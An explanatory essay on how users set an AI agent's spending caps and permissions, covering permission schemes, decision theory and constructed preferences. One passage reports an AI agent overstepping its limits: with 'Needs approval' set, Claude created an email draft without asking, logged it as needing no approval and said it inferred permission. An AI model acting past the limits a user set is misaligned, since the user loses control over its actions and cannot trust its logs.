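# Setting an AI agent's risk limits when users form their preferences while being asked

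## What users are asked when they set an agent's limits

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to act on a person's behalf with little supervision. It can buy a plane ticket, answer an email or delete old files. Its mistakes can cost money or destroy things, so the companies that sell agents let users set limits on what the agent may do on its own, such as a spending cap or a rule that it must never delete a file.

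Setting a limit means stating a preference, which is a ranking of one thing above another. For example, a person might rather face ten interruptions than lose one file. Elicitation is any procedure that obtains a person's preferences, whether by questions, choices or observation, so a settings page is a form of elicitation. The default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing, such as when they skip the page.

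The more autonomy an agent has, the more depends on the settings its user chose beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and very little power to do harm. The paper's scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches, returning for feedback and preferences, and the user may have no way to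 take control directly. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

Users have to give an agent standing rules, which are limits on a whole kind of action, set before the agent proposes any particular one. The agent could instead stop before every action and wait for a runtime approval, the user's yes or no to that one action, but people stop reading the prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point to earlier research on privacy settings and security warnings, in which users who faced too many prompts tended to grant more than they should. Constant approval also defeats the purpose of having an agent. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls an agent that needs a yes for every purchase "a faster checkout button". The company can't easily choose one policy for everybody either. Michael and Roesner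 give the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognized airlines, which would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who wants the details to go nowhere.

A user who has never employed an assistant gives a personal agent access to her card, email and files so that it can book travel and shop for her. Such agents are on sale. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements and meetings among the things that dots, OpenAI's consumer agents, can take on. Before the agent starts work, the user must choose how much it may spend without asking her, and whether it may send messages and delete things on its own. She has no spending limit in mind. A cap of $50 would stop the agent at nearly every hotel booking, while a cap of $2,000 would let it buy flights for the wrong weekend.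 If it has to ask before deleting, she may spend an evening confirming the removal of four hundred newsletters, but if it can delete without asking, it may also delete the one email she needed.

### The forms the question takes

Commercial agents mostly ask users to set a rule for each kind of action. When a user connects an email account to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the settings list each permission with three choices, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Many products use some version of this scheme, which is familiar from mobile phones. The system stores the user's choices and, when the agent attempts an action, allows it, blocks it or waits for the user's answer. The scheme is quick to understand but rather coarse. A single setting for sending email covers both a thank-you note to a friend and the acceptance of a contract, so the owner in the example has to choose the same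 rule for both.

For spending, users set a number instead of a switch. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a wallet that Claude and ChatGPT agents can spend from. Its users can restrict it to purchases under $100, or require a notification before any purchase. The system checks only the price of each purchase against the limit. This doesn't cap total spending, since five purchases at $90 would all pass and cost $450. Payment companies are planning finer controls. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported in June on a deal that would let users combine spending caps with merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

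Even a total cap conveys little of what the user wants. Wagman imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user gets the wrong holiday even though every payment falls within the limit and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

Some products instead ask for one setting that covers everything the agent does. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automatic review, in which a language model approves actions in the user's place. Michael and Roesner found it switched off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let the model approve file reads while still approving deletions herself. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a similar "auto mode", and another mode in which neither the user nor a model reviews actions. In the running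 example, the owner would answer a single question about how independently the agent should work, and her answer would apply to her card, her outgoing mail and her files, though she may well feel quite differently about each.

Free text allows finer distinctions. The user writes an instruction in an empty box in ordinary words, such as Wagman's example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The system may pass the sentence to the model as a standing instruction, or have a model turn it into a formal rule that other software can check. An instruction to a model is less binding than a price check. Grafana's *Configure Assistant rules*, the documentation for an assistant in a software-monitoring product, warns that rules apply to every conversation but that the assistant is not guaranteed to follow them exactly. The user must also think of the risks herself, and if she has never lost money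 on a nonrefundable fare, she may not think to mention one.

A clarifying question comes later, in the middle of a task. The owner asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the agent offers three buttons: the cheapest room, the one nearest her meeting, or one with free cancellation. Feng and colleagues place this kind of consultation at level 3. The system uses her choice for this booking and may also store it. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. A tap on "free cancellation" might then affect what the agent books for her next trip, although she was thinking only about Lisbon.

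Runtime approvals come last, when the agent is ready to act. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The system records what the user allowed, and the payment network issues a token that stands in for the real card number.

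Some approvals cover a single purchase, while others also cover later actions. A user approves a dot's use of a saved login to a website once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Two of the research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, turn a user's runtime answer into a standing rule for later requests. A third, Prudentia, asks for approval on every request. The dialog box could look much the same in all of these cases, though pressing "approve" would mean agreeing to quite different things.

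Real products mix the forms. In late 2026, a dot's user could write or select preferences under "Custom Rules", and OpenAI ran a separate check before the dot acted (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). The user could also restrict which websites the dot might open and pause it at any time. The user still had to approve each purchase, and on December 2 OpenAI extended purchasing on these terms from its more expensive plan to American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI foresees users handing purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then be setting limits on future purchases in advance, whereas they now approve one basket at a time with the total in front of them.

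### What the system does with the answer

Michael and Roesner's survey gives the most careful account of the several steps between a user's answer and the agent's behaviour. They collected 30 proposals for agent permissions, dropped nine as outside their scope and read the remaining 21 in depth. Of these, eight were peer-reviewed publications, twelve were preprints and one was an open-source program. In May and June 2026 they also tested five commercial agents: Claude, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat mode and in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Using a new account for each, they granted access to an email account or a folder where the product allowed it, gave the agent a task under each available setting, and then revoked the access to check whether the agent lost it.

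Their taxonomy divides the handling of a permission into three steps. Specification is the form in which the user states the policy (they separately classify the form in which the system stores it). Derivation is how the system turns the user's statement into the stored policy. Enforcement is how the system detects a violation when the agent acts. The table gives the number of proposed systems in each category. Some systems fall into more than one category, so the counts for a step can add up to more than 21.

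| Step | Approach | Proposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification by the user | None | 5 |
| Specification by the user | Free text | 6 |
| Specification by the user | Security labels, such as public or private | 3 |
| Specification by the user | Fixed options, such as always, once or never | 5 |
| Specification by the user | Flexible rules within a set structure | 2 |
| Specification by the user | Anything, including program code | 1 |
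| Derivation | None | 1 |
| Derivation | AI prediction from the request or its context | 7 |
| Derivation | AI translation of the user's statement | 4 |
| Derivation | Translation by a fixed procedure | 2 |
| Derivation | Exact use of the user's statement | 9 |
| Enforcement | None beyond the agent's own compliance | 1 |
| Enforcement | Checks that third-party tools supply | 1 |
| Enforcement | Judgment by an AI model | 3 |
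| Enforcement | Checking code that AI writes for each request | 3 |
| Enforcement | Checking code that AI writes once, from the policy | 1 |
| Enforcement | Automatic checks without AI | 12 |
| Enforcement | The user's decision, case by case | 3 |

The derivation step is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal when the owner answers in free text. Suppose the owner writes "don't spend too much on hotels", and a language model translates this into a ceiling of $150 a night. Ordinary code will then block a $160 room every time, but the model chose the $150 limit.

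Michael and Roesner find that researchers pursue three aims: little effort for the user, policies with a formal definition, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Another two adjust their policies based on what the user allows or denies at runtime, but don't let the user prevent or undo the adjustment. Almost all the proposals assume that the company providing the agent is benign. This simplification is common in security research, but it is a large one here because the provider usually also writes the question the user is asked.

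The commercial agents tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to make decisions in ways the user could neither see nor control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for each action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give that approval in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and opened Gmail there without the permission that chat mode required. In old sessions, Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder, and the user could not revoke that access within the app.

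With the middle setting, "Needs approval", which a cautious user would probably choose, Claude created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is harmless enough, since nobody receives it, but users could not switch the behaviour off without cutting Claude's access to the tool altogether. In practice, "ask" meant something closer to "ask when the model thinks it necessary". These products change quickly, and the tests predate dots. The commercial agents generally let users revise their settings later, an advantage over most of the research proposals.

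All of this analysis starts after the user has answered. Security engineers can reasonably take the answer as given, because their task is to make the agent obey it. But the owner in the example had no figure in mind for the cap until she had to enter one. If she enters $200 because the box showed $200 as an example, or chooses "ask" because it was the middle option, the question has helped create the preference it was meant to record. Research on judgment suggests that this often happens. In that case, whoever designed the question has partly set the limit, and better enforcement will only hold the agent more firmly to a number the owner might not have chosen on a different screen.

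## Risk tolerance, and how it differs from a limit

A user's spending cap depends on how much risk she will accept, how often she expects the agent to make mistakes, how much she would lose from a mistake, and how much she minds interruptions. Two users who feel the same about risk may therefore need different caps, and a user's risk tolerance can't be inferred from her cap alone.

### What a risk attitude is

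*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study for the research organization Rethink Priorities, illustrates risk tolerance with two people, Nate and Kate, who are each choosing where to have dinner. Restaurant A is new and popular and takes no reservations, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table. Restaurant B is mediocre but takes reservations, so both are certain of getting in. Both value a meal at A more than twice as much as a meal at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B.

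Nate and Kate have the same values and beliefs, but they choose differently because their risk attitudes differ. A risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to the possible gains and losses of an uncertain action. An AI assistant that knew only the restaurant rankings and the odds could not work out which booking to make for each person.

A risk attitude concerns some quantity, such as dollars or hours. A person is risk-averse in dollars if she prefers a sure $50 to any gamble that pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. Strict risk neutrality is strange at high stakes. It means being indifferent between a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $1 and one that wins $1,000,010 or loses $1,000,001, because both are worth $4.50 on average.

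### Expected utility and the parameter R

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Under expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Caution comes from the shape of the utility function u. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the graph of u is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises. Losing $100 then takes away more utility than winning $100 adds, so the person turns down an even bet for $100.

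Decision analysts, who help people and companies make hard choices by modelling them, often use one particular curve, called exponential utility:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

Here x is the gain or loss in dollars, e is the constant 2.718…, and R is the person's risk tolerance, also in dollars. A larger R makes the curve straighter and describes a person more willing to take risks. As R grows without bound, the person approaches risk neutrality.

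Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, defines risk tolerance for any utility curve as −u′/u″, the slope of the curve divided by the rate at which the slope falls. For exponential utility, the slope is e^(−x/R)/R and it falls at the rate e^(−x/R)/R², so risk tolerance is R at every point. Smith also cites the decision analyst Ronald Howard's interpretation of R as roughly the amount at which a person is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins R or loses half of R. A user with R = $100 would therefore be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50.

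With R in hand, one can put a price on a risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose an agent's action will lose L dollars with probability p and otherwise lose nothing. A sure cost s is exactly as bad as this risk when the two have the same expected utility, which requires

e^(s/R) = 1 − p + p·e^(L/R)

and therefore

s = R·ln(1 + p(e^(L/R) − 1)).

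For a 1% chance of losing $200, a user with R = $100 has a sure cost of s = $6.19. The average loss is only $2, so she would pay $4.19 more than that to avoid the risk. Smith gives a well-known shortcut for small gambles, where the certainty equivalent is the average outcome minus the variance divided by 2R. The shortcut puts the sure cost at $3.98, more than a third too low, because a $200 loss is not small relative to an R of $100. It works badly for rare, large losses, which an agent's user has most reason to worry about.

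Exponential utility also keeps R the same however rich the person is, so a user with R = $100 must refuse any coin flip that could lose her $70, even if it could also win her a billion. Other concave curves have similar problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximize expected utility. If such a person would turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down one that loses $1,000 or wins any sum, however large. That seems absurd, even though refusing the first bet seems ordinary. An R that suits hotel bookings may therefore be useless for retirement savings, and much of the caution that people show over small sums probably comes from something other than the curve.

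### Caution that lies outside the curve

The same encyclopedia entry compares two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a very good prize. Both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. Under expected utility theory, both must have the same kind of utility curve, although only the first drinker gets less from a second cup.

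Kate's case raises the same problem. A defender of expected utility could say that she assigns a lower utility to restaurant A because she dislikes the uncertainty. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this makes her look like a third diner, Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at A. An assistant would need to tell them apart, because if A began taking reservations, Kate would want to go there and Tate still wouldn't.

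The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives caution a separate place in the formula. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best. The person is sure of at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement on it then counts according to the probability of doing at least that well, after a risk function r has adjusted that probability:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)·(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

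If r(p) = p, the calculation is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better gets a weight of only 25%, and the person is cautious. Suppose Nate and Kate both value restaurant B at 10, restaurant A at 22 and failing to get a table at 0, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table at A. They differ only in r. Nate, with r(p) = p, values trying for A at 11 and goes there. Kate, with r(p) = p², values it at 5.5 and goes to B.

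Buchak's theory can also fit a pattern of choices that expected utility cannot. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people would take a sure $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first preference requires 0.11·u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Critics reply that people who follow theories like Buchak's may make plans they later want to abandon, or may turn down free information. The second objection matters for agents because a question to the user is partly a way to inform her.

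Loss aversion is another source of caution. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people make choices, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, so the value curve has a kink at the reference point. In *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Fishburn and Kochenberger found that utility was typically about 4.8 times as steep below a person's target as above it. That estimate is old and shouldn't be treated as a constant of human nature.

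Loss aversion makes people cautious in some choices but not in others. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment from 1966 in which subjects were indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. The gamble was worth 30 on average, so the subjects were risk-averse. But they were also indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and an 80% chance of losing 200. That second gamble lost 160 on average, so they were risk-seeking when neither option offered a gain.

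A user with a new personal agent could have almost any reference point. If she moves $500 into the agent's wallet and thinks of it as already spent, a wasted $200 may feel like a smaller benefit from the agent. If she still thinks of the money as her savings, the same mistake feels like a loss, and she will probably want a lower cap. An analyst who fits a single R to her answers will attribute the effect of her reference point to the curvature of her utility function.

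### When an agent should ask

Even a perfect measurement of the user's risk attitude would not determine when the agent should stop and ask her. In an example with invented figures, the agent is about to buy a nonrefundable $200 ticket. There is a 1% chance that the ticket is wrong and she loses the whole price. The agent can buy it right away or ask her first, which takes some of her attention. If the agent asks and the ticket is wrong, she notices and stops the purchase with probability q. Otherwise she approves the mistake and loses the money. For simplicity, the example assumes that she never blocks a correct purchase.

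If the user is risk-neutral, buying without asking costs her pL on average, or $2. Asking costs her c, the value of her attention, plus p(1 − q)L for the mistakes she misses. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

c < p·q·L.

If she catches 60% of errors, the chance to check is worth up to $1.20 of her time, or about three and a half minutes at $20 an hour. If she catches 14%, it is worth only up to $0.28, or about 50 seconds.

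Now let the user have R = $100. As worked out above, the 1% risk is as bad for her as a sure cost of $6.19. If the agent asks and she catches 60% of errors, the chance of a loss falls to 0.4%, which is as bad as a sure cost of $2.52. The question is worth the difference, $3.67. If she catches only 14%, the chance of a loss falls to 0.86%, the sure cost to $5.35, and the question is worth $0.84. In general, she should want the agent to ask when

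c < R·ln(1 + p(e^(L/R) − 1)) − R·ln(1 + p(1 − q)(e^(L/R) − 1)).

The cost of attention can be a separate term on the left side because it is certain, and with exponential utility, a certain cost doesn't change her attitude to the remaining risk.

Going from risk neutrality to an R of $100 roughly triples what a question is worth, while raising the catch rate from 14% to 60% more than quadruples it. The cautious user who misses most errors should therefore accept less interruption ($0.84) than the risk-neutral user who catches most of them ($1.20). If a limit measured only caution, the cautious user would accept more. Both catch rates are assumptions here, but experimenters can measure how often people notice an agent's bad actions.

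Researchers who model the timing of an agent's questions often leave out the user's risk attitude. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, schedule confirmations during a long task to minimize the expected time to finish it correctly. The schedule balances the time users spend on checks against the time lost when an early error spoils later steps. In an experiment, 48 people supervised agents with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. But a schedule that minimizes average time is risk-neutral in time, so it would suit a user who can accept an occasional very late finish better than one with a deadline.

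The burden of an interruption isn't fixed either. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who oversees several agents. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person, the time she spends answering and the delay to each task. An agent can also search for the missing information itself, such as a delivery deadline in earlier orders. They prove that the best order for answering questions depends on every question in the queue, so no ranking that considers each task alone can be optimal. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it works.

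On synthetic test cases, the method cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes the person always answers correctly (q = 100% in the ticket example). Asking would then be worth the full $2 to the risk-neutral user and $6.19 to the cautious one. The result about queues is also a problem for settings pages, because a user who sets her limits in advance can't know what else will need her attention when a question arrives.

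### What goes into a cap

The best cap on a single purchase is the price at which asking the user becomes worthwhile. Suppose again that a mistake wastes the whole price, that the user catches 60% of mistakes, and that a question takes attention she values at $0.50. For a risk-neutral user, the best cap is c/(p·q), the value of that attention divided by the product of the error rate and the catch rate. The table shows the best caps at three error rates for this user and, for comparison, for the same cautious user as before.

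| Error rate the user expects | Best cap if risk-neutral | Best cap if R = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $833 | $224 |
| 1% | $83 | $61 |
| 5% | $17 | $15 |

In this illustration, the user's expectations about errors usually matter more than her risk tolerance. If she expects an error in one purchase out of twenty, her risk tolerance hardly affects the cap. It has a large effect only when she expects errors to be rare, because the cap is then high enough for a single mistake to hurt.

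The table also shows why nobody can infer a user's risk tolerance from her cap. A user might enter $61 because she has an R of $100 and expects errors in 1% of purchases. She might also enter $61 because she is risk-neutral and expects errors in 1.37% of purchases, or because she is risk-neutral, expects errors in 1%, and minds interruptions less than the table assumes.

A first-time user may have no error rate in mind. She has never seen this agent buy anything, and she has probably never counted how often she spots a wrong date on a confirmation screen. She may instead base her cap on a news story about an agent that went wrong, or on what she would trust a human assistant with. Unlike her taste for risk, her beliefs about errors can be mistaken, and the company that runs the agent is in a much better position to correct them. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, her best cap rises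 from $61 to $224 with no change in her attitude to risk, but her setting stays at $61 unless someone revises it.

It would make sense for the user to supply her attitude to risk and how much she values her attention, and for the company to supply measured rates of error and detection. The company could then calculate a cap and show her the assumptions behind it. This only works if the company measures those rates honestly, and a company that earns more when its agents act more often has some reason to be optimistic about them.

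Some limits don't reflect a user's risk tolerance. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits from the user's own request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer. It also limits the number of tool calls, based on normal past runs of similar tasks. A user may also choose a cap for reasons unrelated to mistakes. If she has only $300 to spend this month, her cap is a budget, and it would be just as useful with an agent that never made mistakes.

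### Money, privacy, embarrassment and irreversible loss

All the calculations so far measure losses in dollars. Agents can also leak secrets, offend people and destroy files, and a person's attitude to financial risk may not carry over to these harms. *Risk Aversion*, a book chapter on the website of New York University's business school, gives the example of a mountain climber who refuses to buy stocks or to drive without a seat belt. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* discusses a philosophical version of this question, which is whether a single risk function r in Buchak's theory can apply to all of a person's decisions.

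Money is the easiest case because amounts add up and a refund can repair a loss. The harm from a privacy leak, such as the agent sending the user's passport number to a stranger, depends on who receives the information and may not appear for years. The first leak may also do most of the damage, since a tenth stranger adds less harm than the first did. Under exponential utility, by contrast, each further dollar of loss hurts more than the last. An R estimated from questions about money would therefore be a poor guide to how the user feels about a second leak.

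How much an embarrassing message harms the user depends on who receives it. She may only have to apologize if a clumsy message goes to an old friend, but she could lose the job if the same message goes to an employer. The agent can also hurt other people, for example by forwarding something a friend told her in confidence, and her own tolerance for risk is not a good measure of how much risk to impose on the friend.

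The calculation above shows how irreversible loss differs from the others. If deleted emails stay in a trash folder for 30 days, the user has a month to notice a mistake, and most mistakes do little harm. If the agent deletes them permanently, she can catch a mistake only if the agent asks first. She might sensibly choose "ask" for permanent deletion and "allow" for moving emails to the trash, with the same attitude to risk in both cases. Different limits therefore don't by themselves prove that her risk tolerance differs.

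Asking a user what she would pay to prevent each kind of harm gives a value for L in dollars, so the formulas above can be applied. This may work for a late fee or a day's inconvenience. It is less likely to work for the only photographs of a dead parent, since she may be unable to say whether losing them is worse than losing $5,000, better, or exactly as bad. Expected utility theory requires that a person can compare any two outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists goods that resist such comparison among the main challenges. A user who can't make the comparison can still tell the agent never to delete photographs, but nobody could calculate that rule from her R.

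## Whether a risk tolerance exists before the question

The formulas above assume that the user has a risk tolerance, R, before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists think this is wrong for unfamiliar decisions, where a person often forms a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. This is called a constructed preference. The owner in the running example, who had no spending cap in mind, may have no R in mind either, in which case measuring R more carefully would not help her.

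The argument for constructed preferences has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person already prefers one option to another, she will rank them the same way under any two equivalent methods of asking.
2. On many questions, people rank the options differently when the method changes.
3. So on many questions, people form their preferences in the course of answering.

The first premise relies on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ordering of options. Preferences often fail this requirement, unlike weight. The heavier of two stones is heavier on both a pan balance and a sliding scale.

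### Preference reversals

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). Participants considered pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average.

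In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. A student who prefers the P bet should not ask more for the $ bet, but 127 of the students (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but asking more for the P bet, was rare, and 83% of students never made it. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and these ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

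No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash. Eleven still reversed. The experimenters then tried to talk these eleven out of it, if necessary by describing a "money pump". In this scheme, a student buys the $ bet at his high price, swaps it for the P bet he says he prefers, and sells the P bet back at his low price. He ends up with less money and neither bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

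Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people arrive at each answer. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the safer bet's high chance of winning counts for more. One student said his valuation of the $ bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". In another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected only choices, and the size of the possible win affected only prices.

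Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals as they applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the experiments, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the P bet in one typical pair asked a higher price for the $ bet.

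A reversal could still come from circular preferences, which would not violate procedure invariance. Slovic describes a test for this that he developed with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $7. The experimenter offers her a sure $5. If she prefers the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet, her preferences are circular. If she prefers $5 to either bet, her own choices show that she overpriced the $ bet. In the test, 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $ bet was by far the most common cause.

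The same thing happens without gambling. In a problem about highway safety, 67% of respondents chose a program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one. Other respondents saw the problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. According to Slovic, people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust a number to make the options match.

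An agent's settings page uses both choice and matching. Picking "ask" over "allow" is a choice, but entering a spending cap is closer to matching, because the user looks for the amount at which an interruption becomes worthwhile. If the laboratory results carry over, the fear of losing something important may influence her choice of "ask" more than her cap. The two settings could then imply different attitudes to risk, even if she enters them within a minute of each other.

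Slovic concludes that preferences are "often constructed—not merely revealed" by elicitation. He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and doesn't extend it to everyday preferences such as whether someone likes coffee. Setting limits on an agent for the first time seems to be well within the kind of choice he describes.

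### Noise, practice and basic values

The simplest rival explanation is noise. A person may have a preference but sometimes misreport it because she is tired or misreads a number. Any two error-prone methods of asking will then sometimes disagree. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a small model. It assumes that a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, however the experimenter asks, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The table shows what the students in the first experiment did.

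| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

The error rates cancel out of the algebra, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p = 0.5, so no value of p fits the data. At p = 0.5, errors would also produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, whereas the students made one kind nearly fourteen times as often as the other. A richer model could assume that people who misprice $ bets tend to price them too high. That assumption would need an explanation, and one is the tendency to start from the amount to win.

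Plott, one of the economists who had failed to make reversals disappear, later proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, explains that on this hypothesis each person has coherent preferences, but her decisions don't necessarily reveal them. Biases can influence her on an unfamiliar task. With enough incentive and experience, she makes choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. The hypothesis contradicts the first premise of the argument, because it allows a preference to exist even if a person's first choices change with the method used to elicit them.

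Some experiments support Plott's view. Slovic reports that two research teams finally eliminated reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the traders may not have discovered anything about themselves. A trader can become consistent, and so avoid the penalties, by lowering her price for the $ bet or by choosing that bet instead. Her consistency doesn't show which answer, if either, matched a preference she had at the start. Sugden adds that he and his colleagues often found violations of expected utility theory that persisted after repeated practice with real incentives.

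Kahneman, whom Sugden quotes, objected more generally to Plott's use of preferences to explain rational choices and psychology to explain the deviations. He compared this with a science of vision that studied only illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. By analogy, a single psychological process might produce both the steady and the unsteady answers.

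Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis is of little help to someone setting up an agent, because she enters her cap once, without practice, and may not find out for months whether it was a good one.

Experience with prices seems to make preferences steadier. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies, one of which offered Americans a box of two macarons or, a week later, a box of three. Among participants who chose between the boxes, 43% preferred the larger one when the smaller was available immediately, and 88% did when both were about a year away. Among those who instead said how much they would pay for each box, the share favoring the larger one rose only from 76% to 88%. The paper's explanation is that naming a price reminds people of what similar goods cost, which makes them less dependent on the options in front of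 them. The owner may well have a steady idea of what a hotel room in Lisbon should cost, but an agent's freedom to spend $200 without supervision has no market price for her to compare it with.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has described a range of views on how many of people's preferences exist before they are asked. At one end, people have articulated values, so they already have an answer to almost any question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive everything else. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) takes a position near the second end. It argues that nobody can know what she wants in every possible situation, so people build specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative".

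For example, the owner may firmly believe that she should never lose anything irreplaceable and that small interruptions are a nuisance. Neither belief contains a dollar figure, so to fill in the box she has to work out what they imply for a spending cap. She might reach $200 after thinking about her bank balance or $500 after thinking about the price of flights. On this view, the argument is right that she had no cap before the question, but she already held the values behind it.

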